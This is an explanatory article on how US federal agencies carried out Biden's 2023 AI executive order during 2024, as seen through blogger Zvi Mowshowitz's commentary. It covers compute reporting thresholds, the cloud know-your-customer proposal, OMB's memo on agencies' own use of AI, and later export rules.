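# Zvi Mowshowitz on what federal agencies delivered under Biden's AI executive order in 2024

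## The order's deadlines and Mowshowitz's first reading of it

Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set US federal policy on AI for a little under fifteen months. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, which can draw on powers Congress has already granted but cannot create new ones. Congress had not agreed on AI legislation, and the administration resorted to executive power for that reason, according to *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* by the Washington think tank CSIS. The order gave federal agencies a long list of tasks, most with due dates, and the agencies delivered most of the results in 2024.

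Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger in New York, read the whole order when it appeared and commented on what followed. He had been a professional gambler and trader, and wrote weekly posts on Covid-19 before turning to AI. He told the podcast Complex Systems, in the episode *Bet on it*, that he tried weekly AI posts after others urged him to. He calls himself a journalist on the introductory page of his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, and warns there that he publishes too fast to check every fact. He believes that sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone and wants governments to be able to restrain its development. On most other subjects, he sides with people who complain of overregulation.

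Each of his numbered weekly posts follows a rough template. It opens with everyday uses of language models, which he calls "mundane utility", then covers fakes, lost jobs and new products, and reaches catastrophic risk towards the end. Regulation usually comes past the middle, under headings such as "The Quest for Sane Regulation". In *AI #64* that section follows an item on lobbying by the big technology companies. In *AI #88*, from late 2024, it is next to sections on national security memos, the EU's AI Act and a possible Texas law. He leaves it out in quiet weeks. *AI #45*, from January 2024, has twenty sections and none on regulation, though it lists the order among the previous year's big moments in AI governance. He covers larger events in separate posts, and he wrote two about the order.

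### Deadlines and instruments

Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI went through the order line by line and counted 150 requirements (*By the Numbers*, 2023). More than 50 federal bodies led on at least one of them. The Executive Office of the President had 25 and the Commerce Department had 24. Forty-two requirements had no deadline. Of the other 108, nearly a fifth were due within 90 days and 94 percent within a year. Deadlines were most common in the section on safety, where 90 percent of the tasks had one. The researchers had found with earlier AI orders that agencies verifiably completed tasks with deadlines at a considerably higher rate than those without.

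All the deadlines were counted from 30 October 2023. On or just after each of the four main deadlines, the White House published a fact sheet listing what agencies had done.

| Clock | Deadline | Example of a task | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 28 January 2024 | Make developers of the largest models report to Commerce | 29 January |
| 150 days | 28 March 2024 | Instruct agencies on their own use of AI | 28 March |
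| 180 days | 27 April 2024 | Propose identity checks on customers of foreign cloud resellers | 29 April |
| 270 days | 26 July 2024 | Issue guidelines on generative AI and on safety testing | 26 July |

The tasks also differed in whom the result would bind, which matters more than the deadlines. The strongest instrument was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Commerce could use it to compel companies to hand over information without waiting for a new statute. Biden told the department to use it on owners of very large computing clusters and on developers of a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a large general model that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) and how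 they protected them (Federal Register, 2023). They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

A proposed rule is weaker, because nobody has to obey it until the agency has collected comments on the draft and issued a final version. Biden asked Commerce to propose rules on foreign customers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the legal term for rented computing, storage and networking. A memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to agencies, binds the government immediately but affects companies only as suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, writes technical guidance that companies are mostly free to ignore. A report binds nobody, and the official who receives it may or may not act on it.

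Sorted this way, the order's demands fell mainly on the government itself, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies it accordingly. A week after the signing, however, the GW Regulatory Studies Center, in *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), predicted that the compliance and testing requirements would hit the industry "like a battering ram" and raise the barrier for newcomers who had had no say in them. It also noted that courts were growing less willing to let agencies stretch old statutes to new purposes, which could limit such requirements. The prediction depended on agencies turning their tasks into binding rules, whereas the direct duty that the signed order placed on AI developers was to report.

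### "It mostly demands a lot of reports"

Mowshowitz spent Halloween reading the order, which is nearly 20,000 words long, and published *On the Executive Order* the next day. His summary begins, "It mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government." He expected those reports to lead to more reports and many meetings. He found little substance in most sections. He called the privacy provisions "all talk", considered the help for workers paperwork, and found even less in the section on international relations. He made an exception for easier immigration for AI specialists, which looked to him like an effort to do something. He considered the safeguards for synthetic biology the closest thing in the order to a restriction.

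Mowshowitz still saw substance in the order. Its list of reports showed which worries the administration took seriously and which agencies might get jurisdiction. He sketched rules that could grow out of it, including safety measures for training and releasing very large models and limits on foreign access to computing power, and called the order "the prelude to potential government action". He thought people who wanted rules within a few years should be glad of the order, while those who hoped for no AI regulation for many years and did not fear the most advanced models should be sad that it existed. He belonged to the first group and ended the post by saying he was happy with the order.

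Mowshowitz acknowledged a weakness in his own case. People might mistake the order for substantive action, which could then become less likely. A commenter under the post raised the same worry, that AI companies could now tell the public they were already regulated. Mowshowitz didn't answer this concern, which only the agencies' later conduct could settle.

The louder objections came from people who thought the order went too far, and Mowshowitz collected them in a companion post, *Reactions to the Executive Order*. James Broughel, writing in Forbes, accused the government of regulating first and asking questions later. Mowshowitz replied that the order was "the Ask Questions First document", perhaps to excess. He took Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, more seriously. Thierer feared that agencies would gradually turn voluntary guidelines into back-door regulation.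 Mowshowitz agreed that rules tend to ratchet upwards and that this does great harm in other fields. But he objected that the critics' only alternative was to do nothing, indefinitely, about a technology that he thought might lead to human extinction.

Mowshowitz himself objected to parts of two definitions in the order. The order took its definition of AI from an existing statute, which covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Mowshowitz thought this both too narrow and too broad. A system that generated its own objectives might not be covered, and he wondered whether the image generator DALL-E was, while an automatic toilet flusher perhaps was. He asked GPT-4 for a better definition and preferred the result. The fault probably mattered most for provisions about "AI"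 in general, such as those on agencies' own use of it. The order defined the largest models separately, and he called that definition mostly excellent. He objected only to its fixed minimum of tens of billions of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), because he expected that smaller models might become dangerous too.

His other complaint was about the use of the Defense Production Act. He thought the reporting duties themselves "eminently reasonable" but asked whether presidents could please stop invoking that law. He did not explain why, but Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher whom he quoted in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, argued that governments typically reserve the act for war or national emergency, and that using it here makes people see AI as a security issue. Mowshowitz credited the magazine Reason with raising the matter as well. Without a new statute, though,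 a president had few other ways to compel AI companies to disclose anything, so anyone who wanted the reports in early 2024 more or less had to accept the use of the act.

### The 10^26 threshold

Developers had to report a model if its training used more computation than a set amount, called a compute threshold. Until Commerce defined its own criteria, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Owners of a computing cluster had to report it if the machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Commerce could change all of these numbers.

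Under a common rule of thumb, training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 operations, which is less than a hundredth of the order's 10^26 threshold for models. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23. Outside estimates put GPT-4 near 10^25 or somewhat higher, and Mowshowitz concluded that probably no existing model met the threshold. A computing cluster exactly at the separate threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations per second, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or a little under twelve days, at full capacity to train a model that did meet it. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, estimated that such a cluster would take roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's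 H100 chips and knew of no public information that anyone had one.

The measure is attractive because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Mowshowitz endorsed the chosen level in *On the Executive Order* because he thought a lower one would have seemed unreasonable and drawn more resistance, while a higher one would have had too little effect. In the companion post, he added that he knew of no workable alternative to computation as a gauge of danger. Legal scholars have considered wider uses for it, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests, among other things, treating computation as evidence in a lawsuit of how foreseeable a harm was.

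Others disliked the threshold for opposite reasons. Ng argued that small companies would eventually cross it as computing power became more widely available, and that governments should regulate applications instead. An update to *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI*, from the technology publisher O'Reilly, objects that the disclosure rules would not affect ChatGPT or any other current service, because they applied only to models using orders of magnitude more computation. Estimates for GPT-4 put the gap nearer to one order of magnitude, but the rules still probably covered no model in use on the day the order was signed.

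A reader in the comments went further and called the threshold unreasonably high even for an imperfect civilization. The reader argued that reporting is a small burden for a company, and that many people saw a real chance that within three to five years a model trained with 10^26 operations would be capable of causing extinction. The reader also expected the public and the press to side with the government if companies complained. Mowshowitz replied that a substantially lower threshold would have been a strategic error and very hard to get the Biden administration to accept, because it would have affected firms beyond the major laboratories right away and provoked a bad reaction. He acknowledged that he might be wrong and noted that the government could still change the threshold.

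Mowshowitz and the reader disagreed about the politics but hardly about the burden, which Mowshowitz also thought trivial next to the price of that much computing. His companion post offers some support for his guess, since the order provoked fury even though no model had clearly crossed its threshold. But the fury could also support the reader's case. If opponents protest that loudly about a duty that affects almost nobody, the high threshold may not have won much goodwill. The reader's own benchmark was a poor one, however. The reader wrote that very few companies train above 10^20 operations, but on Heim's figures a single H100 could perform that many in about fourteen hours, so a threshold there would have covered university labs and hobbyists. A threshold such as 10^25 would have been a more serious alternative.

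Mowshowitz also did not treat the 10^26 threshold as permanent. As training methods improve, the same amount of computation yields a more capable model, and he wrote in *Reactions to the Executive Order* that the government might one day have to lower the threshold. Ng's pocket-watch argument supports raising it.

### How to judge 2024

If the order was a prelude, it matters both whether agencies completed each deliverable, meaning a document, rule or action due by a set date, and whether it led to anything beyond a report. Stanford HAI's public tracker covered completion, with separate columns for the White House's account, the responsible agency's account and what outsiders could verify. Its researchers marked a task "implemented" only when they found enough public evidence apart from the White House fact sheet. But a draft regulation can arrive on time and still bind nobody a year later,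 so people who share Mowshowitz's hopes and people who share Thierer's fears both need evidence of final rules and of changes in what agencies and companies did.

In November 2023 Stanford HAI suggested that the tight deadlines might reflect a push to finish as much as possible before a new president could revoke the order. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In 2026 Mowshowitz reviewed the posts he had once picked as his best on AI. He listed *On the Executive Order* among those that later events had made outdated, and wrote that the order had "essentially failed".

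## The 90-day report and the cloud know-your-customer proposal

The first round of deadlines expired on 28 January 2024. The next day, deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed convened senior agency officials as the White House AI Council, and the White House announced that agencies had completed every 90-day action in the order. It listed safety measures first: reports from developers of the most powerful models, a draft rule for cloud companies, and risk assessments from nine agencies on AI in critical infrastructure. Most of the other actions were meant to build capacity, such as a pilot scheme to lend researchers computing power and a drive to hire AI specialists into government.

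Stanford HAI checked the list against public evidence available by 8 February and published the results in *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024). The researchers matched the White House's 29 actions to 31 of the order's 150 requirements, 21 of which were due within 90 days. They confirmed that 11 of the 21 were fully implemented, found eight in progress, and could not confirm two.

One reason was that some tasks have no natural end. The State Department had begun a pilot for renewing visas inside the United States, but the order also required enough visa appointments to remain available for AI experts. In other cases officials kept the details secret. The Department of Homeland Security released little about the infrastructure assessments, and the researchers accepted that even a list of late agencies might reveal who was unprepared. They were less forgiving about the Department of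 Transportation, which had supposedly set up a working group and asked several advisory bodies to look at AI. A transport working group hardly needs secrecy, yet they could find no specific information about either step beyond the White House's own fact sheet.

Stanford HAI reported a 90 percent success rate, but that counts tasks in progress as successes. Only 52 percent were publicly confirmed as fully implemented. Missing public evidence doesn't prove that an agency failed to act, and the researchers considered the disclosure a large improvement on earlier AI orders. They also found early work on eight requirements that the White House had left out. A bigger limitation is that some tasks were easy to mark complete, such as the cloud rule, which only had to be drafted.

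### Reports from the developers

The Defense Production Act demands had more immediate force. The White House said that by 29 January the government had used the act to require developers of the most powerful systems to report to Commerce, especially on their safety tests, and owners of large computing clusters to disclose them. Commerce did not disclose what it had asked or what the companies had told it. Stanford HAI, relying on public statements and independent reporting, marked the task as in progress.

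The early reports presumably dealt mostly with plans, since no existing model had probably crossed the 10^26 threshold. The reporting duty did not oblige anyone to stop or delay training. In *On the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz had summed up the practical rule as "do whatever you want as long as you tell us what you did". Outsiders could not tell whether the duty had changed any developer's behaviour.

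In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that companies above the thresholds report every quarter on their plans for the following six months. The bureau would then send questions, including some about the models' safety and reliability, and companies would have 30 days to answer, as the law firm Baker Botts explained in *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development* (2024).

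The bureau kept the threshold for models at 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Akin Gump in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, it also kept the computing threshold for clusters but raised the minimum network speed from the order's 100 gigabits a second to 300. Companies would therefore not have had to report clusters with slower links. Comments closed on 11 October, fourteen weeks before Trump revoked the order.

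In a comment on Mowshowitz's companion post, *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a reader quoted a concession that the reporting duty might grow over time into an undue burden and spread to more systems, followed by "I don't expect it, but it makes sense to keep an eye." The reader asked whether the best time to push back was right away rather than in a few years. The September draft did make the procedure more elaborate, but it did not extend the duty to smaller models, and its cluster test was narrower than the original.

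### Two orders in one proposal

Commerce published its cloud proposal on the day of the progress announcement. The White House described the proposal as a duty to report foreign customers who train the most powerful models. The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), is much broader, and most of it would apply to customers who never train a model.

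The proposal began with an order on cyberattacks that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. Foreign attackers can rent American servers, use them to steal data or spy, and move to new ones before investigators catch up. If they rent through a foreign reseller, there may be no record of who they are. Trump told Commerce to propose a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires a seller to verify its customers' identities, as banks must. Commerce asked for advice in September 2021 and received 21 comments, but did not publish its draft until January 2024.

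By then section 4.2 of Biden's order had added two instructions. Under 4.2(c), cloud providers would have to report foreign customers who train large models that could aid cyberattacks. Under 4.2(d), they would have to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. Commerce combined these with the 2021 instructions and so delivered the reseller checks about three months early. According to *Can BIS Control the Cloud*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, policy researchers and Microsoft already supported using KYC to prevent misuse of AI computing, and the Centre for the Governance of AI had worked out the idea in more detail.

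Each American cloud provider would have to run a customer identification program and collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. It would then have to determine which customers were foreign and verify their identities. If a customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25 percent of it or exercise substantial control. Commerce did not require national identification numbers and let each provider choose how to verify customers, as long as the method led to a "reasonable belief" about their true identity.

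A provider would need a procedure for customers it could not verify, such as refusing or closing the account. It would have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify every year that the program was up to date. Commerce could exempt a provider that followed good security practices to deter abuse.

American providers could do business only with foreign resellers that ran an equivalent program. If Commerce asked for a copy of a reseller's program, the provider would have ten days to supply it. If evidence emerged that a reseller was not carrying out its program, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

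A provider would have to file the AI report when it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Commerce's examples included finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into giving up access, and spreading disinformation. Commerce would set the technical conditions separately and could revise them as the technology changed. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid reporting by deliberately failing to look. The report would contain only the customer's identifying details and the fact that a training run existed.

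Commerce could also impose "special measures" that barred or restricted accounts for a particular foreign person or for people in a particular country. It would first have to investigate, consult other departments, and weigh the effect on legitimate business. Violators of the rule would face civil or criminal penalties. Commerce took comments until 29 April.

### A foreign firm and its reseller

Suppose a Polish software company wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and Commerce has adopted the order's threshold as its technical condition. The company rents a cluster in Texas from a Norwegian reseller that has an account with an American cloud provider. One founder owns 30 percent of the company and another owns 20 percent. The reseller has to verify the company and the founder who owns 30 percent. It doesn't have to verify the other founder unless that person exercises substantial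 control.

The reseller then reports the training run to the American provider, which passes the report to Commerce. The report identifies who is training the model but includes nothing about the model's safety tests, and the company does not need Commerce's permission to continue the run.

On a cluster exactly at the order's threshold, the run would take about 23 days at full capacity, or 58 days at a more realistic 40 percent. If Commerce decided during the run that the company was dangerous, it would have to investigate, consult, publish its decision and wait another 30 days for a special measure to take effect. The company could easily have finished training by then. The proposal would have helped officials find out who had trained a model, but they could not have counted on it to stop a run already under way.

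Mowshowitz had discussed these provisions briefly in *On the Executive Order*. He wrote that once a customer's request crossed the threshold, a cloud company would have to report it "and more or less do KYC". He took section 4.2(d) to extend KYC to any foreigner seeking a cloud account. That section covers only customers of foreign resellers, but the 2021 order already covered direct customers, so his description fairly matched what Commerce later proposed. He also noted that officials would presume any model above the order's threshold to be dangerous, and that even then the response was to "file a report first". He called the next two parts of the order "straight up good" but did not say the same of this one.

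There is no confirmed comment by Mowshowitz on the finished proposal or on the January announcement. His weekly post of 18 January, *AI #48*, appeared eleven days before the announcement, and its section on regulation doesn't mention the order. The post does address the science fiction writer David Brin's doubt that anyone could keep track of AI developers well enough to enforce a moratorium. Mowshowitz answered that only a handful of organisations could train the most advanced models, that there were only so many large data centers, and that a single supply chain produced all the new AI chips. He was arguing that a pause was feasible, not defending cloud KYC, but reports on foreign training runs would depend on the same concentration of developers, data centers and chip production.

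### Breadth, cost and evasion

Commerce called its definition of infrastructure as a service "expansive". The definition covers any service, including a free trial, that provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software of their choosing. Commerce thought this would include content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, and services that translate domain names into numerical addresses. Those examples fit the definition awkwardly, since their customers often run no software on them. The i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained in its comments (2024) that the definition "Lacks a Coherent and Rational Scope".

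The objection is a good one, at least for the AI provisions, because nobody trains a large model on a service that looks up web addresses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the department to write separate rules for the two presidential orders, which would have let a short rule on large training runs proceed without a dispute over web hosting. The department could also have narrowed the definition after reading the comments. Mowshowitz made a similar point in *AI #48* about a bill against AI impersonation. He found its definitions too broad in places, but said critics should calm down because Congress could fix the wording before the bill became law.

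The cost is harder to judge because Commerce's estimates vary so widely. It expected the rule to affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, although Commerce thought most of them probably did not resell cloud services. Designing an identification program would take a manager 80 hours and cost $9,440. Checking a new customer would take about twenty minutes and cost $39. The industry would pay $77,880 a year for those checks if 20 firms each had 100 new accounts, and $71.5 million if 1,837 firms each had 1,000.

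The highest count of firms is almost certainly too high, but 1,000 new foreign accounts a year looks low for a large cloud company that lets people sign up online. A provider with a million such accounts would pay $39 million a year at Commerce's rate, though it would surely automate much of the work. Small resellers could adopt their supplier's program instead of writing their own. Some of the businesses that commented in 2021 worried more about losing sales, because foreign customers might switch to providers outside the United States if the U.S. government could cut off their access.

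Other commenters had told Commerce that competent attackers would get around identity checks. This seems right for ordinary cyberattacks, since an attacker may need only a few cheap servers and can rent them with a stolen identity or through a front company. Providers also would not have to verify American customers, so a foreigner could pretend to be one. Commerce evidently saw this problem, since it asked whether the information it wanted would let providers tell foreign customers from others. The Chamber argued that good security practices would work better than identity checks.

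A very large training run is harder to hide. Even with the chips running at full capacity, the Polish company would need roughly 50,000 H100s for 23 days, which would cost about $55 million at two dollars per chip per hour. A provider would notice such a customer and would probably want to know who was paying. The company could still use its own chips, rent from a provider with no American connection, or try to split the work across several accounts, but these ways of avoiding a report are expensive or technically awkward. So the narrow AI provision had a better chance of catching its target than the much broader identity checks.

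### From identity checks to export licenses

Commerce does not appear to have made the proposal final. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instructions behind the AI reports and reseller checks. The original identity checks came from Trump's own 2021 order. His notice extending the national emergency over cyberattacks, in the Federal Register (2026), still lists that order among the measures taken under the emergency, so Commerce could presumably return to that part of the draft.

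Know-your-customer requirements reappeared in export controls in January 2026, in a Bureau of Industry and Security rule on advanced chips for China. As a license condition, the buyer had to screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Applicants also had to list remote users who were located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies were.

A broader rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it as an interim final rule, which is binding immediately while the agency collects comments. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from avoiding existing chip restrictions by using data centers in third countries.

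The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 is rated at roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, compared with about 50,000 for the order's cluster test.

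The 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies mainly to identify and report customers from every foreign country. The November rule applies to customers based on where their companies are headquartered, and it requires a license, which officials can refuse. The Polish company with its cluster in Texas would have been reportable under the proposal, but the new remote-access control does not apply to it. If the company had a Chinese parent and the cluster were in Norway, the supplier would need a license before sending chips there for the company's use. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a license if they want to continue. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

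## Rules for the government's own use of AI

While the cloud proposal remained a draft, Biden could give his own agencies binding instructions on their use of AI. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo usually called M-24-10, set the rules agencies had to follow for most uses. OMB issued it on 28 March 2024, the day of its 150-day deadline. Biden signed a separate National Security Memorandum for military and intelligence systems on 24 October 2024.

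Whichever department uses it, AI is excluded from M-24-10 if it forms part of a "national security system", the legal term for computer systems that serve purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. The Defense Department therefore had to follow M-24-10 when it used AI to screen job applicants for office work, but not when it used AI to guide a missile. Intelligence agencies didn't have to follow the memo's main risk rules at all. Some commenters on the draft wanted OMB to change these exemptions, but OMB (2024) refused, citing limits in the Advancing American AI Act and Biden's instructions in the order.

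The ideas in M-24-10 predate the order. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace them to a decade of advocacy by civil society groups, industry and academics. That advocacy led first to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding 2022 White House document, and then to the memo.

### Officers, boards and inventories

Mowshowitz did not expect much from this part of the order. In *On the Executive Order* he agreed that the government should use AI to improve its services and should hire people who understood it. He also saw an obvious danger, growing over time, in bringing AI systems into government. But section 10, which contained the instructions, seemed to him to consist of committees, reports and boards, and he wrote that he was "so happy" not to work for the government.

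Mowshowitz was most doubtful about recruitment. The order called for a "talent surge", and he said he had heard how the government hires and what it pays. He could guess what would attract good candidates but had "zero idea" how to do it within the federal system. Britain's Foundation Models Taskforce seemed to be getting good people, but he thought they came for its mission and that Washington had no good way to copy that. He also noted without objection that the order discouraged agencies from banning "general AI" and encouraged them to limit access according to specific risks. The provision was about generative AI, such as chatbots.

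OMB gave every agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer, who would promote the use of AI, manage its risks and make sure the agency did not use systems that broke the rules. The officer could keep another post, such as chief information officer, but had to have significant expertise in AI. The 24 large agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act also needed an AI governance board. The deputy secretary had to chair the board, which had to include senior officials from areas such as privacy, civil rights, procurement and budgets and meet at least twice a year.

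Agencies also had to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. From 2024, they had to mark the uses that could affect people's rights or safety and explain how they were managing the risks. The Defense Department did not have to list its uses individually, but it had to publish totals for those within the memo's scope. Every agency had 180 days to publish a compliance plan or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. OMB required a new plan or statement every two years until 2036.

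### From classification to shutdown

Many uses of AI needed little more than an entry in the inventory. OMB applied stricter rules to two categories. AI is "rights-impacting" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects a particular person's or organisation's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It is "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB listed dozens of uses it presumed to be in one of these categories, such as controlling electrical grids, predicting crime and screening tenants.

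Suppose a federal agency uses a vendor's model to freeze benefit claims that look fraudulent. OMB counts the model as AI because it learned from past cases. OMB would not count software that only followed rules people had written, such as freezing any claim whose bank account appears on ten others. OMB presumes that detecting fraudulent use of government services is rights-impacting. The chief AI officer could overturn that presumption with a documented risk assessment, perhaps if investigators read every claim anyway and used the model's score only to decide which to read first. In this case the score stops the payment, so the agency has to follow OMB's minimum practices by 1 December 2024.

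The agency begins with an impact assessment, which covers the model's purpose and expected benefit, how it could fail, and the origin and quality of its data. If the vendor won't share the data, the agency must at least get an adequate description of it. The agency then tests the model in conditions close to real use, and officials who had no direct part in developing the model review the results.

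If 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, the model might catch 800 of them but also freeze 2 percent of the 99,000 honest claims, or 1,980. About 71 percent of the frozen claims would then be honest. OMB set no maximum error rate. The agency has to judge whether the model's benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks, and should not use it if they don't.

The agency also has to compare results across demographic groups. Suppose a fifth of the honest claims come from an ethnic minority, and the model freezes 4 percent of those and 1.5 percent of the rest. The overall rate is still 2 percent, which would not show the difference. The agency would have to look for a cause, such as zip codes that stand in for ethnicity, and correct any disparity that leads to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias.

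If the agency goes ahead, it has to notify people whose claims the model helps to reject and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human. It doesn't have to let claimants opt out of the model, because OMB made an exception for systems that agencies use only against fraud. It must also consult the public, but it can talk to a representative group instead of people suspected of fraud.

The agency has to stop using the model on 1 December if it hasn't put these practices in place and has no extension or waiver. If it continues using the model, it must monitor it and repeat the real-world test at least once a year. If the gap between the groups widens again and the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it must stop using the model for decisions. It must also stop "as soon as is practicable" if any other risk to rights or safety exceeds an acceptable level and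 the agency's countermeasures fail.

OMB also allowed some exceptions:

| Exception | Who decides | Grounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determination | Chief AI officer | The use doesn't fit either definition | Annual certification |
| Extension | OMB | The agency can't feasibly comply in time | One year, no renewal |
| Waiver | Chief AI officer | Compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Annual certification |

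Waivers look like the weakest point of the rules. Chief AI officers, who were also responsible for promoting AI in their agencies, could grant them without OMB's approval. But they had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary of its reasons unless law or government policy prevented it. One commenter doubted that OMB could legally order agencies to stop using AI that broke the rules. OMB replied that the AI in Government Act of 2020 supported the requirement.

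### A fact sheet and a short comment

Mowshowitz wrote only briefly about the memo in *AI #58*, a week after it came out, mostly quoting Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Blueprint. Venkatasubramanian called the memo "where the rubber meets the road" and praised its list of rights-impacting uses and its requirement that agencies be ready not to deploy a system. He also thought it did not go far enough in some ways and that much would depend on the chief AI officers.

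Mowshowitz looked at the White House fact sheet and found "government-speak" that left him unsure how useful or annoying the policy would be. He had read the full order, but he didn't have time to read the full memo. The next item in his post, an agreement between the United States and Britain to test the most advanced models together, was closer to his main concern.

In *AI #88*, Mowshowitz criticised the EU's AI Act and a draft Texas bill for regulating particular uses of AI. He thought governments should focus on the most capable models and let people use them freely. The M-24-10 memo also regulates particular uses, but it restricts only the government, and Mowshowitz did not say whether his objection extended to that.

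### What Stanford found

Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, searched the public records of 266 federal agencies up to 20 October 2024 and found named chief AI officers at 80 of them, or 30 percent. But all 24 major agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had publicly named one, as had nine of the 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 employees.

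Nineteen of the 24 agencies published their compliance plans on time, and the other five did so within weeks. Of the 11 other large agencies, three met the deadline by publishing either a plan or a statement that they did not use AI, and three more did so soon afterwards. In total, 30 of the 35 agencies, or 86 percent, published one or the other. Under a similar requirement from Trump's first term, only five of 40 agencies had published plans.

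Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, was less impressed. In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, Tobin-Miyaji (2024) counted only about half of agencies as compliant at the deadline and thought the published plans revealed too little about the systems in use. The difference is partly due to how agencies are counted. By Stanford's figures, 22 of the 35 large agencies (63 percent) met the deadline, while 55 of all 266 (21 percent) had published anything by late October.

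The Stanford study also gives some support to Mowshowitz's doubts about hiring. It found that 89 percent of the chief AI officers agencies had named already had another major job, which OMB allowed, and that only one agency had brought in someone from outside government. Of the 80 officers, 45 had worked in technology outside government, but few of those seemed to have worked mainly on AI. About two-thirds of agencies did not specifically request money for AI in their 2025 budgets. The Defense Department requested $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer. The other agencies that requested AI money asked for an average of $270,000 to support the officer's work, perhaps enough for one or two people.

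Of the 42 agencies that filed full plans, 37 mentioned an internal AI governance body, but far fewer described safeguards for generative AI. Twenty-five said they were developing guidance on it, 14 specified safeguards and oversight, and nine explained how these worked. Twenty-eight agencies described barriers to using AI responsibly, most often a lack of resources, expertise or technical infrastructure.

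The researchers collected their data six weeks before the minimum practices took effect, so they could show that agencies had appointed officials and written plans, but not whether any had switched off a system such as the fraud model.

### The National Security Memorandum

Section 4.8 of the order gave officials 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to submit a proposed memorandum to the president. Biden signed it 90 days after that deadline, when he had only 88 days left in office. Officials may still have met the deadline by sending him a draft in July.

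In 2023, Mowshowitz complained that section 4.8 showed how narrowly national security officials think about threats. When the memorandum appeared, he went through it section by section in *AI #88*, shortly before the presidential election. He thought undecided voters would not get a more detailed statement of AI policy.

The first part was about keeping America's lead in AI. Biden told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use all available legal authorities to bring in foreign specialists. He also told agencies to simplify permits for AI infrastructure and to look for weak points in the supply chain. Mowshowitz wanted to shout the immigration policy "from the rooftops", but he thought it absurd that American companies would lose their lead without government help.

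He also complained that the memorandum didn't mention outright theft of model weights. That may have been too harsh. Biden told the government to guard "critical technical artifacts", meaning things that would make a powerful model much cheaper to recreate or use, and a model's weights fit that description.

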